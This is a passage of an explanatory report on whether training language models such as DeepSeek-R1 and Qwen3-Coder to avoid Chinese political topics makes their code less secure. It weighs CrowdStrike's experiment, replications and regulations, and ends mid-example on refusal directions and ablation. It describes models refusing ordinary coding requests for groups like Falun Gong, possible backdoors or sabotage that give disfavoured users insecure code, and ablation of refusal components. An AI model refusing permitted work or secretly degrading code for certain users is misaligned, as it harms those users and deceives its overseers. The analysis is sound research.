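# Whether training a language model to avoid political topics makes it write worse code

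## Topic avoidance, code quality and the claim that one harms the other

A large language model generates text, including computer code, by predicting one small piece at a time. Most companies that build these models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons. Chinese companies also train theirs to avoid certain political subjects or to give officially approved answers about them. These subjects include Tibet, the Uyghurs of Xinjiang, the status of Taiwan, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned.

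In November 2025, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, although the coding task was otherwise the same. One explanation is that training the model to avoid political topics had the unintended side effect of damaging its coding.

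### How a model learns to avoid a subject

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The model can then continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model useful and acceptable.

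Refusals come mostly from post-training, and developers teach them in two ways. They can use examples, where they pair a forbidden question with the reply they want and adjust the weights to make that reply more probable. Or they can use rewards, where the model writes several replies, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Refusal training is any post-training that makes a model decline requests. Censorship training is post-training that makes a model refuse, deflect or give an approved answer on politically sensitive subjects.

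DeepSeek used both methods for R1. Its own account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes about 800,000 worked examples and then a round of reward-based training, in which the model wrote a group of answers to each question, usually 16. The algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, sets how strongly the training encourages or discourages it. In an invented example, 15 answers to a question about Tibet discuss it freely and score 0, while one declines and scores 1. The refusal then has an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so refusing becomes much more likely next time. The advantage doesn't depend on why the refusal scored well. The update could therefore strengthen a narrow rule (decline questions about Tibet's political status) or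 a much broader one (hold back whenever Tibet comes up), and which one it strengthens depends on the rest of the training data.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in a written reasoning trace before giving its final answer. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final answer. The safety reward covered the trace as well, and came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The training to avoid unsafe content therefore also applied to the text in which R1 plans its programs. For programming contest problems, the reward came from hidden tests of correctness and speed, so a program that passed them would have received the full reward even if it left a database open to attack.

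It is less clear how much of the safety data was political. The labels followed "predefined safety guidelines", and the company's in-house safety test has categories for discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, but no separate category for politics. The claim that R1 went through censorship training rests mainly on inference from its behaviour and from the rules its maker works under.

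*Adversarial Alignment* (2026), a paper by other researchers, gives an example of what such training can involve. It assigns language models the roles of attacker, actor and critic. It instructs the attacker to write answers that smear China, and the actor to answer accurately and "positively" from the Chinese position. The goal is an approved-line answer, a reply that repeats an official position in place of the facts rather than refusing.

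In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 avoids and that three Western models do not flag as harmful. R1 gave template-like answers favourable to China to 97.3% of them and openly refused the other 2.7%. Counting only refusals would therefore miss nearly all of the avoidance in that collection.

There is also some evidence that political avoidance follows a different pattern from ordinary safety refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the wording of a request became more extreme, while Chinese models refused even a plain factual question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. If the topic alone triggers refusal, whatever the user wants done with it, a coding request that mentions the topic might be refused too. That is a reason to take the side-effect explanation seriously,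 though questions about history are very different from requests for code.

### Weights and server filters

A company can also block political content without changing the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's online service compares each user message with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the system sends the conversation to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with a list of safety standards, and may then retract the reply. On the company's 1,120 test questions, this filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised its rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. A user may not be able to tell whether a rejection came from the filter or the model.

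The distinction matters because R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run them without DeepSeek's servers. Local copies lack the filter but keep whatever the model learned in training, since that is part of the weights. CrowdStrike therefore tested the raw weights, and Naseh and colleagues found that R1's political avoidance persists in locally run copies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a component of R1's internal activity linked to alignment with Chinese government positions, and a similar one in Qwen3, a model from Alibaba.

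One result is hard to reconcile with this. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 China-related questions to several models and measured how far their answers differed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. R1's answers differed clearly in all ten categories, but those from the copy of R1 that Amazon hosts on its cloud service did not. Either the two copies differ, or something in the hosting, such as a filter or a hidden instruction added to every prompt, changes the output. The locally run copies are better evidence about the weights, but a report of bad code from "DeepSeek-R1" means little unless it specifies which copy wrote the code and whether any filters or added instructions were in use.

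### Why Chinese developers train for avoidance

The legal basis is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which cover anyone offering such services to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it and correct the problem through measures such as "model optimization training". Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for services that could influence public opinion.

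In February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, introduced numerical targets. It was the current guidance when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Under this guidance, a provider should prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not, then draw at least 300 at random from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second. A separate set of at least 2,000 questions tests the content of answers, at least 90% of which must be free of 31 listed risks.

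*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps all these thresholds. It is a full national standard and has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek helped draft it. Violations of core socialist values come first in its list of risks. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, one body central to the drafting helped produce a set of sample questions that specify what would count as a violation and are marketed as a supplement to the standard.

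Both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard define "model-generated content" as the model's direct, unprocessed output. Read literally, this means that a developer cannot use a server filter to get a failing model through the 90% test and has to change the model's weights instead. The bank of questions that the model should answer must also include China's political system, ethnicity, history and beliefs, so a developer cannot comply by making the model refuse everything on those subjects. The developer has to train the model to answer some questions about them and refuse others, and the Tiananmen result above suggests that the line between the two often ends up in the wrong place.

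None of the tests covers code that the model writes. The national standard calls for security audits of the code the developer uses to build its system, and for regular checks that the model contains no backdoor. TC260 also asked providers to watch for AI that writes malware, but set no test for it. A request for a login page for a Tibetan school belongs in neither refusal bank, so a developer could pass every test without measuring how the model handles such a request.

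It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, doubts that firms rushing to release models will follow every guideline. The rules give DeepSeek a strong motive for censorship training, but they don't prove what the company did to R1.

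### Five ways for code to be worse

"Worse code" can mean any of these outcomes:

- **Refused:** the model declines to write the program.
- **Unfinished:** it starts, but leaves out parts or stops early.
- **Invalid:** the code breaks the rules of its programming language and will not run.
- **Functionally wrong:** the code runs but does the wrong thing.
- **Working but insecure:** the code does what the user asked and contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

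Refusals, invalid code and insecure code differ in how likely the user is to notice them. A refusal is obvious at once and invalid code fails the first time someone runs it, but an insecure program can stay in use for years. CrowdStrike gives examples of all three from R1, and they may have different causes.

A single quality figure does not show the difference. In a hypothetical test, two models, A and B, each receive 100 coding requests, first plain and then with a trigger phrase that names a sensitive group or place irrelevant to the task. The two models do equally well on the plain requests.

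| Outcome | A and B, plain | A, with trigger | B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Unfinished | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Invalid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Functionally wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Working but insecure | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Working and secure | 80 | 60 | 60 |

If "quality" is the share of requests that end in a working, secure program, both models fall from 80% to 60%, even though A only refuses more often while B writes 20 more insecure programs than before. The vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs judged to contain a serious flaw, distinguishes the two, but it can also rise just because a model refuses more. If refusals are excluded and only working but insecure programs count as flawed, A's rate rises by a quarter, from 8 in 98 (8.2%) to 8 in 78 (10.3%), although A wrote no more insecure programs than before. If a study reports only one of these figures, readers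 can't tell whether the model refused more requests or wrote more insecure programs.

### What counts as spillover

Spillover is an unintended effect of refusal or censorship training on a task the training did not target, in this case writing code. Several other things can be mistaken for it.

The most closely related problem is over-refusal, in which a model over-applies the behaviour it learned and declines a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. Researchers have standard tests for this, such as XSTest, which includes harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse. Over-refusal can account for the first of the five outcomes, but it cannot explain why a model would agree to write a program and then write it badly. It may also be intended, since a developer might be content for its model to refuse requests from Falun Gong.

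Safety training can also make a model worse at everything. Researchers call this the alignment tax or safety tax, an idea that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) counts code completion among the abilities at risk. The loss can be large: in *Safety Tax* (2025), training two reasoning models on a dataset of direct refusals lowered their reasoning accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as

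$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before safety training and $\theta$ for the weights after it. A negative value is the tax.

A tax of this kind would lower R1's code quality with or without Tibet in the prompt, so it cannot explain a gap between the two. The effect at issue comes and goes with the topic. If $Q$ is average code quality, the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

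$$S = [Q_\theta(\text{trigger}) - Q_\theta(\text{plain})] - [Q_{\theta_0}(\text{trigger}) - Q_{\theta_0}(\text{plain})]$$

where $\theta_0$ now stands for the weights without censorship training. Say a model scores 80 on plain prompts and 79 on trigger prompts before that training, and 70 and 55 after it. The general loss is 10 points. The part tied to the topic is (55 − 70) − (79 − 80), or −14. CrowdStrike could measure only the first bracket, because DeepSeek has released no version of R1 that lacks the censorship training and is otherwise identical. The second bracket might be zero. It might also not be, for reasons that have nothing to do with censorship.

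A planted backdoor would produce the same pattern on purpose. The developer, or an outsider who goes unnoticed, adds training examples that pair a trigger with bad code, and the model learns the pairing. Deliberate sabotage is a wider category that includes any decision to give certain users worse code, whether through a backdoor or by other means, such as a hidden instruction on the server. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Outputs alone will rarely show whether the cause is spillover or sabotage, because the two differ in what people put into the training and why.

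Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid the topic of Tibet, notices during testing that its code for Tibetan customers has become less secure, and releases it anyway, perhaps because a fix would cost money or weaken the avoidance. Does the less secure code still count as spillover?

DeepSeek made a similar but harmless choice with R1. It added a reward for keeping the reasoning trace in one language, found that this slightly lowered performance, and kept the reward because people found the traces easier to read. DeepSeek accepted the lower performance but did not aim for it. By the same logic, the Tibetan case is still spillover after the developer discovers the flaw, because the training was aimed at something else and the discovery doesn't change the weights. The developer's responsibility does change, because leaving the flaw in place is now a choice. The case would become sabotage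 if the developer kept the training because of the insecure code. No test of the model could reveal that motive, though internal documents might.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that censorship training makes R1 write worse code needs all of the following to be true:

1. Code really is worse when the topic appears.
2. The developer trained the model to avoid that topic.
3. What the model learned in that training becomes active during an unrelated coding task.
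4. This activity lowers the quality of the code.
5. Nothing else explains the difference.

Whether the code is worse has to be measured separately for each of the five outcomes. If a faulty judge or an unlucky sample explains an apparent decline, there is no need to look for another cause.

The second premise is fairly well supported, since the rules require avoidance and local copies of R1 show it. But "that topic" has to mean the particular trigger phrase, because a model might have been trained heavily to avoid Falun Gong and very little to avoid Tibet. The claim would then predict a bigger effect for Falun Gong.

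The side-effect explanation depends on the third and fourth premises, which behaviour on political questions supports least. R1's reply to a question about Taiwan's history shows how it learned to handle such questions. It does not establish the third premise, that the same learned response is present when a user requests a database script and the instructions mention Taiwan. Even if the response is present, the network may represent the prompt as politically sensitive and still write exactly the code it would have written otherwise. The third premise can therefore hold without the fourth, which is that the response makes the code worse. To establish the fourth, an experimenter would have to interfere with the learned response, for example by ablation (removing one component of the model's internal activity), and see whether the code improves.

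The last premise is stronger than the claim needs. The claim would still hold if censorship training caused half of the difference and something ordinary, such as the effect of any unusual detail in a prompt, caused the other half. It fails if another explanation accounts for the whole difference.

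## The main evidence: DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong

The first premise, that R1 writes worse code when a sensitive topic appears in the prompt, rests mainly on an experiment CrowdStrike published in November 2025. The company listed every phrase it added to its prompts but gave a vulnerability rate for only one politically sensitive combination, so anyone checking the finding has to work from a few figures or repeat the experiment.

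### How the experiment worked

CrowdStrike put together 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, including databases, web development and cryptography. It gave the model each task under 121 different system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. All of them began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most then said whom the code was for by naming a kind of customer ("for an industrial control system"), a place or group ("based in Tibet"), or both.

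A model's output varies between runs, so the team sent every combination five times. This produced 250 responses for each system prompt and 30,250 (121 × 50 × 5) for each model.

The listed phrases add up to 121 prompts if 13 name a particular organisation and the other 108 pair each of 12 settings with each of nine geopolitical options. The 13 organisations are four cybersecurity companies (including CrowdStrike itself), three technology companies, one company each in social media, pharmaceuticals, retail and cars, and two non-governmental organisations. The settings are 11 descriptions, such as a bank, a think tank or a control system, plus no description. The geopolitical options are Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong, the USA, the Islamic State, and none.

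CrowdStrike tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and several other models, including a smaller distilled version of R1, which showed similar and often stronger biases, and two Western open-weight models. For the Western models, the company published only how often they wrote vulnerable code on plain prompts and noted that Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong. One of the two wrote vulnerable code on 16% of plain prompts, according to Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. CrowdStrike did not publish how the security of their code changed when prompts mentioned Tibet. This is a serious gap, because the same rise in vulnerable code in a Western model would mean that Chinese censorship training was not needed to produce it.

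### How reliable the judge was

An LLM judge graded the programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). As a check, a human annotator at CrowdStrike graded 85 randomly chosen responses using the same scheme. The judge and the annotator agreed on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of cases. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of programs it flagged that were actually vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs it flagged, was 0.89.

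An accuracy of 91% on 85 programs means eight mistakes, and an F1 of 0.89 with eight mistakes means the judge correctly flagged between 31 and 34 programs. It therefore flagged at least 36% of the sample as vulnerable, almost twice R1's rate on plain prompts. Many of the 85 programs may have come from weaker models, or "vulnerable" in this check may have been a looser standard than the "severe vulnerabilities" of the headline result. CrowdStrike does not state which grades count as severe.

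A judge with a 9% error rate can still detect an effect of about 8 percentage points. If it errs at the same rates for every prompt, its errors shrink a real difference between prompts but don't create a false one. For example, if it catches 90% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 8% of safe ones, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.2.

The main risk is that the trigger phrase itself affects the judge's grades. Programs often contain clues about the customer in comments, page titles or variable names, and the judge is a language model with its own associations. The human check was very unlikely to catch this, because if the 85 responses came evenly from all 121 system prompts, only about eight of them mentioned Tibet.

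### The published results

On plain prompts, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When told in the system prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so 27.2% of the time. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The company also reports, without giving the rates, that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to "significantly less secure code". R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

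The Washington Post had published other figures from CrowdStrike's work two months earlier, on 16 September 2025 according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). CrowdStrike had shared them exclusively with the newspaper, according to OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors*, so they are not an independent check. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces the main numbers. Programs for an industrial control system contained flaws 22.8% of the time when the request named no place or group, and 42.1% of the time when it said the Islamic State would run the system. Requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were only "somewhat" more likely to produce poor code. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong,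 and did not flatly refuse requests for any other region or cause.

Some coverage blurred these distinctions. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan, but only the Islamic State figure comes close to doubling.

That figure fits poorly with an explanation based on Chinese politics. The biggest published rise is for the Islamic State, which Western models also refuse to help and which almost any developer's safety training would cover. The result is consistent with a broader version of the claim, that refusal training of any kind can also make code worse. It is equally consistent with a model that writes bad programs for customers it associates with violence. The November report lists the Islamic State among the phrases tested but gives no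 result for it.

### What the right baseline is

CrowdStrike's headline compares a prompt for a control system in Tibet with a prompt that mentions neither. To isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet, we should compare it with a prompt for a control system in no particular place. The Post's figure for that prompt is 22.8%, so adding Tibet raises the rate by 4.4 points, a relative increase of 19%. Nearly half of the original 8.2-point rise came with the control system.

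This assumes that both reports drew on the same data, which CrowdStrike has not confirmed, though there are signs that they did. The 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong appears in both. In *Prompted to Fail* (2025), a CrowdStrike podcast episode, Stefan Stein, who led the data science team, discusses the project at the company's Fal.Con 2025 event, before the written report came out. Also, 22.8% and 27.2% are exactly 57 and 68 out of 250, but one in four percentages with a single decimal place would match a whole number out of 250 by chance, so this is only a hint. No whole number out of 250 gives the Islamic State figure of 42.1%, but 40 out of 95 does, and about 95 responses would remain after the refusals.

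Chance alone would make two groups of 250 responses differ somewhat. The standard error measures by how much:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two vulnerability rates, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of responses. Dividing the difference between the rates by its standard error gives z. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The table uses 250 responses for each rate except the one for the Islamic State, which uses 95.

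| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet against plain prompt | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 to 15.6 |
| Control system in Tibet against control system alone | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 | −3.2 to 12.0 |
| Control system alone against plain prompt | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 | −3.3 to 10.9 |
| Control system for the Islamic State against control system alone | 19.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 to 30.5 |

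The headline comparison is barely statistically significant by the conventional standard. The fairer one is not close to significant, because a gap of at least 4.4 points in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time if naming Tibet made no difference. Its confidence interval also includes a rise of 12 points, so the figures do not show that naming Tibet is harmless either.

They also don't show that the control system made the code worse, since its own 3.8 points could easily be chance. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested this kind of phrase directly. It gave six models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, coding tasks set in eight critical-infrastructure sectors such as energy and nuclear power. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts, 13.2% from prompts changed only to use the sector's vocabulary, and 11.4% from prompts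 that described the sector in full. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no single sector stood out. If mentioning a control system has no effect on R1 either, then 19% and 22.8% are two noisy measurements of the same rate, and the best estimate of the Tibet effect is between 4.4 and 8.2 points.

### Many comparisons, few tasks

With 121 system prompts, there are 120 comparisons with the plain one. If none of the added phrases had an effect, about six comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level, and around half of those would show worse code. A published result that is the most striking of a large set therefore needs to meet a stricter standard. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which here would require a z of about 3.5.

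The company's choice of example therefore matters. Uren suspected that the report was "cherry-picking particularly egregious results" and assumed that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet in other settings were lower. The report's wording, that the risk rises "by up to 50%", also suggests that 27.2% was the highest rate for any subject Beijing considers sensitive. Six such subjects in 12 settings make 72 combinations. If all 72 had the same true rate as the plain prompt, the highest measured rate would still exceed the plain prompt's measured rate by 8.2 points or more in roughly one experiment out of four.

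Every comparison uses the same 250 plain responses. If R1 happened to do well on those, all the other prompts would look worse. Several significant results could then share one cause, which would make them weaker evidence than they seem.

The rise from 19% to 27.2% amounts to about 20 more vulnerable programs, and the strength of this evidence depends on how they are spread across the 50 tasks. They could come from 20 different tasks, each with one more vulnerable program out of five, which would be overwhelming evidence of a general effect. They could also come from four tasks where R1 went from always secure to always vulnerable, while the other 46 stayed the same. Four tasks would all move in the same direction, whether up or down, one time in eight by chance, so this would be little evidence of how R1 handles any other task.

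The formula above treats the 250 responses as independent, so it cannot distinguish these cases and may overstate or understate the uncertainty. The same tasks appear under both prompts, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, which makes the comparison more precise than the formula implies. But if mentioning Tibet affects some tasks strongly and others not at all, 50 tasks are a small sample to generalise from. Only the results for each task could show which effect is larger.

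### The figure that would say more

CrowdStrike almost certainly has a much better estimate than the one it published. If Tibet appeared in 12 settings, there are 3,000 responses that mention it and another 3,000 from the same settings with no place or group named. Comparing the two sets would remove the problem of the control system, because each setting would appear equally often in both. It would also reduce the standard error from almost four points to about one.

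If naming Tibet adds 4.4 points in every setting, the pooled difference would be 4.4 points, with a z of about 4. If it adds 4.4 points for control systems and nothing elsewhere, the pooled difference would be about 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Selection would also be less of a worry with eight phrases to compare instead of 120 combinations.

The company's statement that mentioning Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet leads to significantly less secure code may already rest on pooled data of this sort. If so, its evidence is stronger than its headline number, and the company could show this by publishing a small table. The report does not name the statistical test or mention any correction for multiple comparisons.

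Pooled figures would also test the prediction that heavier avoidance training does more damage. R1 often refused to write code for Falun Gong but did not flatly refuse for Tibet, so under this prediction the code it did write for Falun Gong should be worse than its code for Tibet. The Post describes both as only somewhat worse, and neither publication ranks them. The same comparison for the USA, which Chinese rules do not require models to avoid, would show how naming any place affects the code.

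### A failed replication

Kroiz and Singh tried to reproduce the effect in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They did the work in MATS, a research training programme, under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. They used 20 coding tasks, two trigger phrases and a control, and took five samples of each. Like CrowdStrike, they had a language model grade the code from 1 to 5, and counted grades of 3 and above as vulnerable. They found no increase in vulnerable code.

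They also tried making the political content much stronger. One system prompt cast R1 as an engineer at an invented company that sells control systems for water treatment, promotes Falun Gong's ideology and wants to take over its Chinese competitors. A second version linked the company to a Falun Gong "terrorist group". In a separate variant, they replaced the five-point scale with a yes-or-no question written for each task. None of these changes produced the result they were looking for. They warned that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

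This experiment would probably have missed CrowdStrike's effect even if the effect is exactly as large as reported. It had 20 tasks with five samples each, or 100 responses per condition. With true rates of 19% and 27.2%, the standard error of the difference is 5.9 points and the expected z is 1.4, which gives about a 28% chance of passing the 1.96 threshold. An 80% chance would require roughly 410 responses per condition. With CrowdStrike's own 250, the chance would be about 59%.

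In the experiment that used the five-point scale, R1's code was vulnerable about 85% of the time before any trigger was added, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test, so the rate could rise by at most 15 points. CrowdStrike's increase from 19% to 27.2% multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 1.6. The same factor would lift 85% to 90%, and 100 responses per condition would detect that increase only about one time in five. A change from grade 3 to grade 5 would not affect the rate, because both grades count as vulnerable.

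One reader suspected that the grader was raising false alarms, then read the programs from the plain prompts and agreed that they were badly insecure. The tasks seem to explain much of the high rate. Many had one safe and one unsafe solution, such as looking up a user by name in a database, where a careless query lets an attacker insert commands. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran measured a rate of 1.8% for R1, using automatic scanners that missed 24 of 90 programs in a later human check. They ran the copy of R1 that Amazon hosts, which produced code for only 43% of their prompts. Three groups have now measured the same model's rate of vulnerable code at about 2%, 19% and 85%. The rate depends so heavily on the tasks and the grading that only comparisons within one experiment mean much.

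Kroiz and Singh's result is therefore weak evidence against the effect. It is slightly stronger evidence against the idea that R1 reacts dramatically to any mention of Falun Gong, because the water-treatment prompts were about as provocative as such prompts can be. Nobody has yet published a replication that uses CrowdStrike's tasks and grading scheme with enough responses.

### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no published retest gives vulnerability rates for a newer DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model when the prompt mentions Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Two companies ran related tests and found that the customer's identity affected the security of the code, but most of their published numbers concern American customers.

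Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, came closest to repeating CrowdStrike's experiment. For its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the firm tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026. It used nearly the same system prompt as CrowdStrike and 27 variants of it, including "for a financial institution based in Tibet", "for a Falun Gong organization" and "for a Uyghur human rights group". One of its eight tasks, a PHP program for PayPal payments, closely resembles an example in CrowdStrike's report.

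However, the firm published changes in vulnerability only for a different phrase, stating that the code is for a US government agency. On a task to build an internal administration console, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by no more than 20%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. The firm also says that topics such as Taiwanese independence led to strong refusals or "noticeably more vulnerable code", but it gives no figures for the code.

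The 130% is a change in an aggregate score, not in the share of programs with a flaw, so it cannot be compared with CrowdStrike's 43%. Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and reports no margin of error. According to its technical appendix, the firm scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. If those runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 phrases, there would be fewer than eight programs for each pairing, although the firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times. Even if Booz Allen released its Tibet results, they would probably cover too few programs to confirm or refute an effect of eight points.

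Booz Allen separately measured how often models refused coding requests whose purpose was itself sensitive, such as a platform for Chinese dissidents to contact the FBI. Average refusal rates were 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 32% for Kimi, 54% for Qwen3-Coder and 80% for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2% for Claude, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). A model trained to avoid the subject might decline such a request even if the training had no effect on its coding. Booz Allen also writes that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of these tasks "in all cases" while accepting a matching version about Russia. That claim contradicts the 8% rate for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

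The other test comes from Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models to remove Chinese government positions and publishes the results. Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service thousands of times, changing only the customer named in the system prompt (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The service lets users register, log in and store private text. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test suite, which avoided the uncertainties of an LLM judge.

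*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group exposed every user's stored text to anyone with an account, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were open to attack, compared with 59% of the neutral customer's.

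The Hong Kong result comes closest to supporting the original claim on a newer model, because Chinese developers train their models to avoid the subject of the democracy movement there. A US defence contractor is not obviously a subject they train models to avoid, so if Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for both, avoidance training is at best an incomplete explanation.

Hirundo's differences are also less certain than their presentation suggests. With 190 apps for each contractor, the gap between 70% and 59% has a z of about 2.3, similar to that of CrowdStrike's headline result. The three gaps also come from different comparisons. One compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor, another compares the Hong Kong group with a neutral customer on data leaks alone, and the last adds a security instruction. An analyst who can choose among customers, outcomes and instructions has many chances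 to find a significant gap. Hirundo had also picked this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the size of the effect on other tasks is unknown. The anoni.net community had found no independent replication by 1 November 2026.

Luria calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early evidence of backdoors". Neither firm claimed that, and Booz Allen wrote that it saw no models inserting backdoors and had no proof that the flaws were intentional.

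Hirundo went further than either by retraining Qwen3-Coder to drop its pro-government answers. Afterwards, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. This is the only published attempt to test the cause by removing it, and the result points towards the political training. It isn't proof, because a gap can lose significance without disappearing, and the retraining may have changed more than the model's politics. In a further comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

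## Whether refusal and coding share internal representations

Hirundo's retraining changed both Qwen3-Coder's political answers and the security of its code, but that result doesn't show how one could affect the other. One proposed mechanism is entanglement, meaning that the internal activity that leads a model to refuse may overlap with the activity it uses to write code. A sensitive word could then make the code worse without triggering a refusal. This would fit CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, where R1 wrote somewhat more vulnerable code without refusing outright.

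### Directions, overlap and ablation

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a vector in 4,096-dimensional space.

To find a refusal direction, researchers collect prompts that the model refuses and similar prompts that it answers. They average the activations of each group at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

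$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

The hat marks a vector rescaled to length 1. The dot product $\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ gives the strength of the refusal direction in any activation $\mathbf{h}$. The same subtraction works for other contrasts, such as prompts on sensitive versus neutral topics.

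The cosine measures how far two directions overlap:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ablation deletes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

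Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the model wrote better code when the first number was higher. A plain coding request produces the activation (10, 0), so its coding component is 10. Mentioning Tibet in the request moves the activation 3 units along the refusal direction.

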